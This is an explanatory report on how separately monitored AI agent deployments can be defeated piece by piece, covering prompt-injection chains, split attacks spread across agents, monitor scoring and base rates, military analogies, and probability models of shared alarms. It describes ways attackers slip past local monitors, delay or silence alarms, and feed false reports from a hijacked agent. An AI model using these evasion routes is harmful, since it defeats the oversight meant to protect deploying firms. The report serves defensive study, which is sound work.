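# Piecemeal compromise of AI deployments that lack shared monitoring

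## What piecemeal compromise means

Piecemeal compromise is the defeat of a system part by part, so that no defender sees or answers the whole attack. When this happens to an army, military writers call it "defeat in detail". This report covers deployments of language models, especially AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, writes text or calls a tool such as a mail client or payment system, then reads the result and continues. A company may run many agents at once, along with user sessions, safety filters and sandboxes, which are closed environments where a program can act without touching the rest of the machine. Each of these separately running parts is a component.

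*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the usual safeguard as a monitor, a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. A local monitor judges one message, step, session or component without seeing the others. Shared monitoring collects and compares evidence from several components, so that events at one can serve as a warning of events at another or explain them.

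### A firm with ten agents

Suppose a firm runs ten AI agents for office work, including one that reads the mail, one that writes code, one that pays invoices, one that keeps the supplier records, and one that answers customers. Each agent has its own sandbox and its own monitor, which writes to a separate log, and nobody compares the logs.

An outsider can attack this firm sequentially, by taking over its agents one after another. The attack might begin with an email containing instructions that the mail agent obeys as though they came from its owner, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker then uses the mail agent to send a message to the coding agent, and works from there towards the agent that pays invoices. At each stage an agent does something outside its job, so its local monitor has a fair chance of detecting the attack. The alert then has to reach the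 other nine monitors. The US standards agency NIST (2017) describes the aim of sharing threat information between organisations as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", and the same applies between agents. If the mail monitor raises an alert at nine o'clock and the attacker reaches the invoice agent at noon, the firm has three hours to lock the payments. Sharing alerts doesn't help if the attacker moves faster than the alert, or if the early takeovers leave no trace.

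In a split attack, the attacker divides a harmful task among several agents and doesn't need to take over any of them. For example, one agent looks up which suppliers the firm owes money, another updates a supplier's contact record, and a third sends a payment. Each agent does its ordinary work, but together their actions carry out a fraud. Pramod and colleagues formally define the attack as one in which an attacker with a harmful intent h sends requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish h, while no single qᵢ does. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, add that harmless users make the same requests for their own reasons. Judging each request more carefully therefore doesn't help, because nothing in the request is wrong.

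Passing alerts from one monitor to another does little against a split attack, because no monitor has an alert to pass. Shared monitoring helps by combining the requests, which together form a pattern that none of them has alone. To do this, the firm must share ordinary records and faint suspicions as well as alerts. It also needs linkage, meaning evidence that two requests, accounts or events belong to the same actor. Sun and colleagues describe the two ways linkage goes wrong. If a monitor divides one attack among several histories, it misses the attack. If it merges the histories of unrelated people, it mistakes harmless requests for an attack and blocks them.

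*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a split attack that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers pursued thirty targets around the world with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used an outside program to divide the operation into small tasks that resembled defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

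One attacker can combine the forms by taking over the mail agent and then using it to pass harmless-looking fragments to the other agents. The distinction still matters because relaying alarms quickly and comparing records that raised no alarm require different systems, and a firm may have one without the other.

### Three meanings of "isolated"

The firm's staff would probably call their ten agents isolated. They could mean that an intruder in one agent cannot move to another, or that a fault in one, such as a crash or a runaway process, does not harm the rest. They could also mean that the agents are monitored separately, so whoever watches the mail agent does not know what the watcher of the invoice agent saw.

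*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. It separates containment failures, in which an attacker's influence escapes the agent where it entered and stays effective elsewhere, from failures of availability and resource isolation, in which one line of attack degrades the service that other agents receive. The survey found far more literature on containment. Its only direct evidence of degraded service came from a single line of work, on blocking behaviour that spreads from agent to agent. The survey treats monitoring as a design choice, called "oversight architecture", which can be local, distributed or central. It notes that a local observer may miss behaviour that runs across several agents or a long stretch of time.

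Barriers to movement and the separation of faults both work for the defender. The separation of watchers may work for the attacker, who gains a fresh start with every component. None of these properties brings the others with it:

| The firm's set-up | Can an intruder move between agents? | Can one fault harm the others? | Do the watchers compare notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight sandboxes on separate machines, ten separate logs | No | No | No |
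| Separate machines, one password for all ten agents, one common log | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tight sandboxes that draw on one overloaded server, ten separate logs | No | Yes | No |
| Tight sandboxes on separate machines, one common log | No | No | Yes |

A firm that sets out to "isolate its agents" could end up with any of these rows. The bottom row combines strong barriers with shared monitoring, which sandboxing allows. Yang and colleagues point out that broad visibility concentrates sensitive data and control in the monitoring system itself, so the firm must trust that system more and its users give up some privacy. It is clearest to reserve "isolation" for limits on what a component can reach, and to describe separate monitors as a lack of shared monitoring.

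### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor typically gives each session a suspicion score and flags any session that scores above a threshold its operator picks. The true-positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) writes them as P(A|I) and P(A|¬I), where A is an alarm and I is an intrusion.

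The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated transcripts and tested several monitors on them. One read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. Its AUROC was 0.96 on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent steps, but only 0.52 on prompt injection. A monitor that saw the same conversation but judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99, respectively. So a good score against one threat is weak evidence about another. These tests also showed the monitor every step in one conversation. If an attacker spread the steps over ten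 agents, the monitor would no longer have that view.

AUROC does not measure when a monitor flags an attack. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the intent-judging monitor flagged 96% of the split attacks at some point, but its first flag fell inside that window in only 17% of them at best. Most of the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

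Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. It is not simply one minus recall, because an attack can go undetected and still fail, or set off an alarm only after it has succeeded. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 computed their own attack success rate, and they differed in what they counted and in what qualified as success, so a rate of 60% may describe different events in different benchmarks.

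False-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless fifty-message sessions. Brown and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and count false positives per harmless conversation. Both choices are reasonable, but a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to catch it.

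### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Let the firm's ten agents handle 100,000 sessions in a month, 10 of them attacks, and let the monitors have a false-positive rate of 1%. The harmless sessions number 99,990, and 1% of them is about 1,000. Even if the monitors catch all ten attacks, the staff face some 1,010 flags, of which about 1 in 100 is real. In general, if a share p of sessions are attacks, t is the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

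pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f, the false-positive rate. Axelsson made this argument for conventional computer networks, using a hypothetical site that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions lowers that share to 58%. If the detector catches every intrusion but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, and Axelsson judged that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms.

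A monitor therefore appears more useful when attacks make up a larger share of its test set. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, reports a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, and calculates that 60% of its alerts are real. In that benchmark, 8.1% of the runs are rogue. At the firm's rate of 10 in 100,000, the same monitor would raise about 5,600 false alarms per 100,000 runs, and fewer than 1 alert in 500 would be real.

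Much lower rates are possible. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters with which Anthropic screens chatbot exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version flagged 0.38% of production traffic and the newer one 0.05%. Those figures cover all flags, right and wrong, but where attacks are rare they lie close to the false-positive rate. For the firm, on the generous assumption that its monitors catch all ten attacks, the numbers come out as follows:

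| False-positive rate | False flags a month | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (the monitor in *StepShield*) | about 5,600 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.38% (the earlier filter in Cunningham and colleagues) | about 380 | 2.6% |
| 0.05% (the newer filter) | about 50 | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 50% |

A flood of false alarms like this has occurred in a deployed product, although its monitors look for bad answers, not attackers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the checks behind MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. On a synthetic test set, only 24 of the checks' 4,002 flags were correct. The team then let a check raise a flag only when repeated runs agreed, chose the judging model for each check separately, and rewrote many criteria so that borderline cases pass. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct,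 and the checks still caught every blatant failure in a separate set.

That remedy suits a school product, but for the firm with ten agents, reserving flags for blatant cases discards the faint signals, which may be all that a split attack leaves. Even strong signals can get lost among false alarms. Suppose the month's ten attack sessions are one sequential attack, with one session at each agent. Each watcher then has about 101 flags to read, one of them real, and no reason within that queue to pick it out. Someone with all ten queues could look for a sender or a phrase that recurs in every one.

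### Questions and evidence

This raises three questions. Can an attacker defeat separately monitored components one at a time more easily than a deployment monitored as a whole? How can separate components warn and check one another? Which lessons from physical fortification apply to software? There are several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

Historical analogy can suggest a mechanism to look for, but it cannot establish that the mechanism operates in software, where a guard is easy to copy and an alarm can travel in milliseconds. Probability models and proofs establish more, but only for situations that meet their assumptions. For example, the limits that Sun and colleagues prove apply to a service that cannot tell which of its users pool their answers, not to one with an independent check on identity.

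Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers can let a monitor read other accounts, hold the rest fixed, and measure the difference. But the settings that allow this control are artificial. In their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues had a single language model write all of the agents' new messages and simulate the tools' replies. They expect such results to overstate real safety, because a live adversary can be more inventive. Yang and colleagues add that a weakness demonstrated in a laboratory may not be common in deployed systems.

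Incidents involve real attackers and losses, but they are few and selectively recorded. The 2025 Claude Code case is public because Anthropic connected the sessions and published what it found. If nobody had connected them, there would be no report, so the record probably undercounts split attacks in particular.

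## The argument from armies and fortresses, and where it fails for software

An attacker defeats an army in detail by bringing most of his force against one small part of it, destroying that part, and moving on to the next. He outnumbers his opponents in each fight even if their whole army is larger than his. In northern Italy in 1796, Napoleon's 37,600 men beat 67,000 Austrian and Sardinian troops because he advanced too fast for the two allies to combine. At Waterloo in 1815 he again tried to fight two armies separately, but the Prussians arrived in time to join the British and Dutch, and he lost.

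Units that can support each other are hard to defeat one at a time. While the attacker is busy with one unit, its neighbours can fire into the attacker's flank or counterattack. To do so, they must learn of the attack, have the attacker within reach, and act before the first unit falls. A river, a hill or a cut telephone line may be enough to keep them from helping.

The firm with ten agents and ten separate logs looks like an army camped in ten valleys. Whether the firm should join its defences for the same reason as the army depends on why division harms an army.

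### Lanchester's square law

The best-known explanation comes from the engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*. He began with a contrast between old and modern weapons. Where men fight with swords, one man ordinarily faces one man, so a general who brings 1,000 men against 500 can get only about 500 of them into the fight at once. Where they fight with rifles, all 1,000 can shoot at the 500. Each side then loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the numbers on the two sides at time t, and all the soldiers are equally effective, then

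dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k is the rate at which one soldier puts opponents out of action. Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, which means that A² − B² stays the same throughout the fight. If A is the larger side, B eventually falls to zero, and the number of survivors is

√(A² − B²),

with A and B now standing for the starting numbers.

Suppose 100 attackers meet 120 defenders. If the defenders fight together, they win and keep √(120² − 100²), or about 66 men. If they stand in two separate groups of 60, the attackers beat the first group and keep √(100² − 60²) = 80 men, then beat the second and keep √(80² − 60²), or about 53. With smaller groups the defenders do worse still:

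| How the 120 defenders stand | Outcome with rifles | Outcome with swords |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 66 defenders survive | 20 defenders survive |
| Two groups of 60 | 53 attackers survive | 20 defenders survive |
| Three groups of 40 | 72 attackers survive | 20 defenders survive |
| Ten groups of 12 | 93 attackers survive | 20 defenders survive |

In the column for swords, each side loses one man for every man it kills, so 100 attackers kill 100 defenders before dying themselves, whether the defenders fight together or in separate groups. Lanchester noted that this is only roughly true, because the last few men in such a fight face several opponents each. Dividing an army therefore harms it to the extent that its enemy can concentrate fire.

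With rifles, the strength of a divided force is the sum of the squares of its parts. In Lanchester's own example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it fights one after the other, since 40² + 30² = 50². If the two smaller armies join first, the ratio of strength is 49 to 25 in their favour.

Lanchester accepted that morale and tactics could change the result, and that a law about averages fails when few men are left. His book was about air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in *Air Power Review*, compared the law with data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey it. Attack and defence followed different patterns, which a law that treats both sides alike cannot reproduce. Even in war, the penalty for dividing a force varies with how the two sides fight, so it should not be assumed for software without checking.

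### Bastions and defence in depth

Fortress builders made mutual support permanent. Defenders on top of a medieval tower could hardly hit attackers at its foot. From the fifteenth century, Italian engineers replaced such towers with bastions, low angular platforms that project from the wall. Gunners in one bastion can fire along the wall and across the face of the next bastion, so each bastion protects its neighbours better than it protects itself. An attacker who masses his men against one bastion is still under fire from the ones beside it. The engineers therefore had to space bastions according to the range of the defenders' weapons.

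Military defence in depth relies on space. The defender holds the front line lightly and gives up ground on purpose. As the attacker advances, his supply lines stretch and his men tire, while the defender gains time to bring up reserves and counterattack. At Kursk in 1943, the Soviet army drew a German offensive into several prepared lines, let it exhaust itself, and then drove the Germans back hundreds of miles.

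Computer security adopted the term "defence in depth" but only part of the idea. In a brochure from around 2000, the US military's Joint Staff compared defence in depth for computer networks to a medieval castle, where an adversary who breaks through one barrier should promptly meet another, and so on until the attack ends. The brochure adds that castle builders also gave defenders the means to fight back, and it describes the twelfth-century stone keep as too passive because it lacked them. NIST's glossary includes only the barriers. It defines defence in depth as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up "variable barriers across multiple layers" of an organisation. The definition doesn't involve defenders retreating or attackers running short of supplies.

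In *Defense in Depth*, a paper written for a security certification, Small (2011) objects that security staff mistake layers for the whole military strategy, when they are only one part of it. The strategy ends with a counterattack that removes the enemy. A private company cannot lawfully counterattack, so an attacker it has ejected can try something else. Small concludes that companies face a permanent siege and should share information with one another and with the authorities.

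He also claims that layered defences, as companies run them, make organisations more vulnerable, but his evidence is thin. It is mainly a list of breaches at organisations such as Sony, Citigroup and the security company RSA. The list shows that layered defences can fail, but it leaves out the attacks they stopped. His point about the missing counterattack doesn't depend on the list. A row of filters in front of an AI agent doesn't tire an attacker or drive him off unless somebody notices him and acts.

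### Where software breaks the comparison

Lanchester's defenders suffer from division because a soldier in one valley cannot shoot into another. A firm that divides its work among ten agents can put a full copy of its safety filter in front of each one. This takes more computing, but each copy is as strict as it would be alone, so the drop from 66 surviving defenders to none has no direct counterpart in software. The firm does divide its evidence, however, because each monitor covers only a fraction of the attacker's activity. The attacker also does not have to choose where to concentrate, because he can send the same message to all ten agents at once.

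The equations also count losses, and an intruder attacking software has few. Lanchester's attackers have lost 20 men by the time they reach the second group of 60, but an intruder who fails to get past a filter usually loses only a little time. If he succeeds he comes out stronger, because he may get passwords from the agent he has taken over and learn which colleague approves payments. The filter blocks the thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, although the people who read its alarms do get tired. A failure sets the attacker back when a defender notices it, since he may lose his account and reveal his method. With ten separate logs, a failure against the mail agent alerts only the person watching that agent, and the attacker can use the same method on the other nine.

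Someone attacking software can also rehearse, whereas a besieging general could not first storm a duplicate of the fortress. Small points out that attackers have access to the same security products as defenders and can test malicious software against them before using it. Someone planning an attack on an AI deployment may be able to rent the same commercial model and practise where the firm has no monitor. However, the attacker's copy lacks the firm's own data, instructions and settings, so a method that works in rehearsal may fail in the real attack.

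An attacker who destroys one company of infantry still has to fight the next, but one who compromises a copy of a program may be able to compromise the rest in the same way, because identical copies share the same flaws. The Joint Staff similarly warned that repeating one method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks, so the strengths of one safeguard should make up for the weaknesses of another. If the firm's ten agents all run on one language model, an email that deceives the first may well deceive the others. Their number then offers little protection, and probability models of common weakness quantify this loss of protection.

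Distance protects a defending army because an attacker's force weakens as it travels, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding named the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962. Small argues that this does not apply to computer attacks, where someone on the other side of the planet can be as effective as someone in the car park. He adds that attackers abroad are often safer because the police cannot easily reach them. A firm therefore cannot give up ground to gain time, as an army can, and has to create the delay itself, for example by holding every payment to a new bank account for a day. This also makes honest suppliers wait, and it is useless unless somebody examines the payment during that day.

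Castle walls stand where the builder put them, and an attacker has to cross each in turn. In a computer system, the layers of defense may all depend on one service that nobody counted as a defense, such as a shared login system or, as in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, a service that supplies software packages to many sandboxes. The Joint Staff brochure describes the general danger that a vulnerable system exposes the systems that connect to it and trust it to be secure.

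The political scientist Martin Libicki took this further, writing that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace" (quoted in Betz and Stevens, 2013, *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*). A destructive message can enter a system only along a path that lets such messages through. On this view, an attack is more like finding a gate the owner left open, perhaps without knowing it was a gate, than like breaking a wall. For example, the email that turns the mail agent against its owner arrives through the channel the firm opened for email.

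In CyberScoop's *AI security's 'Great Wall' problem*, David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, makes the same point about AI agents. His example is the fortress at Shanhai Pass on the Great Wall of China. It fell without a siege in 1644, when its commander, facing rebels behind him and Manchu forces ahead, opened the gate to the Manchus. Schwed argues that the worst failures of AI systems are often actions the agent had permission to take, and that incidents frequently start in the plug-ins, vendor services and coordinating software around a model. He gives no figures for how often. He recommends studying the whole system, including the people who can change it, and keeping a trace from each input to the action that followed.

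Mutual support also works differently. A gun in a bastion hurts the attacker directly. The mail agent's monitor cannot harm an intruder at the invoice agent, but it can pass on what it has recorded and, if the firm has given it the authority, suspend a password or halt a payment. The Joint Staff asked for something close to this when it wrote that safeguards should share data and give one another cues and triggers for action. Unlike gunfire, information can reach all ten agents in the same second, at any distance, and sending it uses nothing up. But an intruder who controls one agent can make it send false information, either reporting that all is well or raising alarms until the others stop work. A monitor with authority to stop every agent is also a valuable target for an intruder.

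The military analogy fits split attacks worst, because the attacker does not defeat any unit. The nearest equivalent in a fortress would be a group of men who enter by different gates, each carrying one harmless-looking part of a weapon. To catch them, the guards at those gates would have to compare what they had let in, because higher walls and guns that cover the next wall would not stop them.

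### What the defender of software can do that a garrison cannot

Some of the differences help the defender. If engineers find a shared flaw that lets one attack defeat all ten agents, they can repair every copy within minutes, whereas a garrison that discovers a weak stone has to inspect and rebuild each wall by hand. A faulty repair, however, spreads just as fast. Quick repair works best for ordinary programs and filters. A weakness in a language model's learned behaviour may need retraining, which takes longer and may not remove it.

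A firm can also discard a compromised component and restart it from a clean image, a copy of the software stored before the attack. A commander cannot restore a fallen bastion and its garrison in this way. But the restored copy has the same flaws as the old one, and a rebuild fails if the source of the trouble survives elsewhere. Small's list of breaches includes a program that recorded keystrokes on the systems of US military drones. A source quoted in the press said, "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back". In the firm with ten agents, rebuilding the mail agent achieves little if the intruder has already moved to the coding agent and can return from there.

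Stolen credentials are easier to deal with than captured ground. A password or access key stops working everywhere once the firm revokes it, although the intruder keeps whatever he has already copied. But the firm has to know which credentials he holds, and that may mean tracing his path through several agents.

The defender can even change the terrain, whereas an army cannot remove the valley its enemy is marching through. Betz and Stevens observe that people can change the geography of cyberspace by switching off its hardware or altering its software, so that actions once possible become impossible, or the reverse. The firm could remove the connection between its mail agent and its payment system overnight, or require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details. An intruder with enough access can also change the terrain, for instance by giving an agent new permissions.

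All of these measures depend on someone knowing that an attack has happened, and most depend on knowing how far it has gone. A local monitor may detect the attack, but determining its extent usually requires records from several components. This gives the firm a reason for shared monitoring that does not depend on Lanchester.

### Whether such comparisons help at all

Betz and Stevens examined the comparisons people use to discuss cyber security, chiefly with physical space and biology, and the military language that runs through both. They grant that military comparisons match much of the daily work. A security team that tests its perimeter and checks its alarms resembles a sergeant major making sure the sentries are awake. But they judge this way of thinking "imperfect and somewhat misleading", partly because of Libicki's point about forced entry. They consider it more important that military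 language encourages groupthink and leaves less room for solving problems together.

They also argue that comparisons can serve the people who make them. Air forces, for example, describe cyberspace as a place in which to "fly, fight, and win", then claim that they are the right service to take charge of it. Similarly, comparing a network to a walled fortress can make every connection look like a weakness. A participant in one of the workshops behind the article countered that relying on others probably makes a country more vulnerable but may also make it more resilient, because an attacker who took the United Kingdom off the internet would also disconnect half of Western Europe.

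Biological language also has limits. A computer virus, like a biological one, copies itself using its host's resources, but it cannot force its way in as a biological virus enters a cell, and it depends on the operating system to run it. Betz and Stevens add that talk of infection can obscure who writes such programs and why.

Betz and Stevens analyse the language used in strategies, doctrine, scholarship and two workshops. They show how people talk and give plausible reasons to think that this affects decisions, but they do not measure whether organisations that think in terms of fortresses buy worse defences than others. They also still use such comparisons themselves, predicting near the end of the article that China's national internet filter will prove no more effective than the Great Wall.

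Bishop and Nance (2011), in *The Strengths and Challenges of Analogical Approaches to Computer Security Education*, argue that comparisons work particularly well in teaching computer security, because students find the subject hard to relate to and can start from something they know. They acknowledge that the method also has difficulties. An essay on the Hurst Publishers website identifies one, the habit of using comparisons "without communicating their point of failure". It describes the line between testing an idea and deceiving oneself as subtle.

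These positions are compatible if a comparison only raises questions and other evidence answers them. An engineer who understands bastions can ask, for each of the firm's ten agents, which other component would notice an attack on it and could stop the attack in time. For the invoice agent, there might be no such component, and a list of each agent's own safeguards would not reveal that gap. Small found his gap the same way, by taking the military strategy seriously and looking for the counterattack.

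The military comparison becomes harmful when people also use it to choose a remedy. Someone who applies the square law to the firm would conclude that ten agents with separate monitors are far weaker than one agent with one monitor, and might merge them all. Merging them would remove the barriers that keep an intruder in the mail agent away from the payments. The firm can share monitoring across the agents without removing those barriers.

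### Why coordination still matters

In battle, coordination lets more soldiers fire at the same enemy, so fewer of those soldiers die. Software defenders get little of this benefit, because attacks do not destroy their filters and the attacker's force does not shrink. Coordination instead lets them recognise an attack whose parts look harmless separately. Each failure also sets the attacker back, because a method that one monitor has caught no longer works on the other nine agents, and the firm learns which agents to rebuild and which credentials to revoke.

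The size of these benefits depends on how likely each monitor is to notice an attack, how often several monitors miss the same one, and whether a warning arrives before the attacker does, so it cannot be calculated from Lanchester's equations.

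## What probability models say about isolated and joined defences

To calculate what the firm with ten agents would gain from joining its monitors, someone has to assign a probability to each monitor missing an attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks because the system's owner doesn't know what the attacker will do, though the attacker may. To the owner, the next successful intrusion is as uncertain as the next program crash. A probability in this sense measures how strongly the owner believes something, and it may be little more than an educated guess. It can still help in comparing designs, because one design may be better than another over a wide range of guesses. The examples below use invented numbers for that purpose.

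### How many components the attacker needs

Suppose an attacker tries once at each of five components, and each falls independently with probability 0.2. His chance of success depends on how many he needs. If any one is enough, he fails only when all five hold, so his chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If he needs any three, it is about 5.8%. If he needs all five, it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Dividing work among more agents can help or harm the firm, depending on what the attacker is after. If all ten agents can read the customer list, a thief who wants the list has ten places to try. A fraudster who must control separate agents for mail, supplier records and invoices has a harder job than one who faces a single agent with all three powers.

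These figures depend heavily on the components failing independently. If all five share one flaw, so that they all fall or all hold, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time whether he needs to defeat one or all five. The shared flaw makes him about 600 times more likely to defeat all five. But it helps a defender who needs all five to hold, because the chance of losing at least one drops from 67% to 20%.

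These calculations also assume that the attacker gets only one try at each component. If he can try each one ten times, with the same chance of success each time, he defeats a given component with probability 0.89 and all five 57% of the time, instead of 0.03%. Barriers in a row therefore give little protection against someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

How hard it is to defeat a group of machines depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, any one of which was meant to be able to keep the service going. An intruder who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about thirteen times the effort. If he finds a flaw that opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers add almost no work. If corrupting one server can subvert the whole set, having thirteen helps him, because he can start with any of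 them.

Economists have studied the related problem of how much effort people put into a defence they share. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, builds on work by Jack Hirshleifer and uses the example of a city wall. In the weakest-link case, the enemy crosses the wall at its lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the builder who makes the least effort. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so safety depends on the greatest effort. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Defenders are in roughly the weakest-link position if an attacker can choose any component, and closer to best shot if the attacker must defeat every component, because a single strong component can then stop the attack.

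In Varian's model, each person chooses an effort x to maximise vP − cx, where P is the probability that the system works, v is what a working system is worth to that person, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines everyone's effort. In the best-shot case, the person with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the others rely on that person. If people differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high c. If people are identical, the size of the group doesn't affect reliability.

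Suppose ten departments each secure their own agent, and an intruder in any agent can reach the customer list. The list may then be only as safe as the department with the least to lose makes it. For weakest-link systems, Varian recommends a legal standard of care, under which anyone who falls short pays for the others' losses. A firm could similarly set a minimum standard for every agent. A single security team that controlled all ten agents would not have this problem, because it arises from each department acting in its own interest.

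### What a shared alarm saves

Suppose the attacker attacks each of the ten agents once, in turn. A monitor detects each attempt with probability d, and the attempt succeeds unless it is detected. If the monitors are separate, a detection protects only the agent under attack and the attacker moves on to the next, so the firm loses 10(1 − d) agents on average.

With a shared alarm, the first detection ends the whole campaign. The attacker takes the kth agent only if he has escaped detection k times in a row, which has probability (1 − d)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities for all ten agents gives the expected loss:

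(1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)¹⁰.

When d is 10%, the firm loses 9 agents on average with separate monitors and about 5.9 with a shared alarm. The table also includes two less favourable arrangements, one where the attacker makes three more attempts before the alarm takes effect and one where the firm waits for a second detection before it stops the campaign.

| Chance of detecting each attempt | Agents lost with separate monitors | Agents lost with an immediate shared alarm | Agents lost if the alarm takes effect three attempts late | Agents lost if the firm waits for a second detection |
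|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

At 30% detection, delaying the alarm by three attempts removes about two fifths of its benefit. An attacker who tries all ten agents at once removes all of it, because every agent has already been attacked by the time the alarm is raised. The attacker may also be able to silence the alarm, and if this happens in one campaign out of five, the average loss at 30% detection rises from 2.3 agents to 3.2.

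A shared alarm doesn't change the chance that the attacker takes all ten agents, because he can only do that if no monitor detects him, and then no alarm is raised. If each attack has a 10% chance of being detected, he takes all ten in 35% of campaigns, with or without a shared alarm. The alarm mostly protects the agents he reaches late. At 30% detection, he compromises the tenth agent 70% of the time with separate monitors and under 3% of the time with an immediate shared alarm. If the invoice agent is his real target, the alarm helps the firm a great deal when he has to work through other agents first, but not at all when he can attack it directly.

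A rule that stops all ten agents on any alarm also stops them on false alarms. If each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, the rule halts work on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of days, which is 35 days a year. If the firm suffers one campaign a year at 30% detection, it loses those 35 days of work to save about five agents. Waiting for two alarms on the same day cuts the stoppages to one or two days a year but saves fewer agents, as the last column of the table shows for a campaign that runs within a single day. The firm could instead keep the one-alarm rule and make the response less disruptive, for example by holding payments until someone has looked at the alert.

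The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. Suppose instead that the ten monitors are identical copies, and that the attacker's method has a 10% chance of setting off all of them and otherwise evades them all. Each monitor still detects 10% of attempts, as in the first row of the table, but the attacker now takes all ten agents 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. The average loss is 9 agents, with or without a shared alarm.

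### Adding up weak signals

A split attack may never set off an alarm, so the firm has to look for it in records that are only slightly suspicious. Suppose a monitor scores every record, and the scores of harmless records follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the attacker's records follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless records and only 13% of the attacker's.

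Now let a shared monitor add the scores of sixteen records that all come from the attacker. The shifts add up to 8. The random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is √16, or 4, where it would have been 16 if the variation didn't cancel. The sum therefore lies two standard deviations above its harmless average, and at the same 5% false-positive rate the monitor catches the attack 64% of the time. If the monitor adds the same sixteen records to 144 harmless ones, the total shift is still 8 but the standard deviation grows to √160, or about 12.6. It then catches the attack only 16% of the time, which is barely better than judging one record alone. In general, n attack records shifted by s and added to m harmless ones produce a shift of

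sn / √(n + m)

standard deviations.

A firm that puts all its logs in one place therefore still has to find the records that belong together. The two linkage errors that Sun and colleagues describe affect detection differently here. A monitor that splits the attacker's records into two histories of eight catches each history 41% of the time. If it instead merges the attacker with nine harmless users of equal activity, the detection rate falls back to 16%.

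Suppose the firm can sort the 160 records by user but doesn't know which of the ten users is the attacker. It has to test all ten, and each test could raise a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the firm must set the false-alarm rate for each test at about 0.5%. It then catches the attacker 28% of the time, well below 64% but more often than if it added all the records together. Some services cannot sort records by actor at all, as Sun and colleagues prove for users whom a service cannot link.

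A false-positive rate of 5% is also far too high when attacks are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, the monitor detects the sixteen linked records only 14% of the time, and it needs about 48 linked records to return to a 64% chance of detection.

The attacker can respond by dividing the task into smaller pieces. If he spreads the same total suspicion over 32 records, shifting each by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the detection rate falls from 64% to 41% even with perfect linkage. This assumes that he can divide the task indefinitely without creating new evidence, such as extra messages or unusual timing.

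Adding records also helps less when their errors are correlated. A busy week, for example, might raise every agent's score at once. If the random variation in any two records has a correlation of 0.1, sixteen linked records give a detection rate of 35%, and no number of records can raise it above 47%. The monitor would do better to measure the busy week's effect separately and subtract it from the scores.

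### Why separate checkers miss the same attacks

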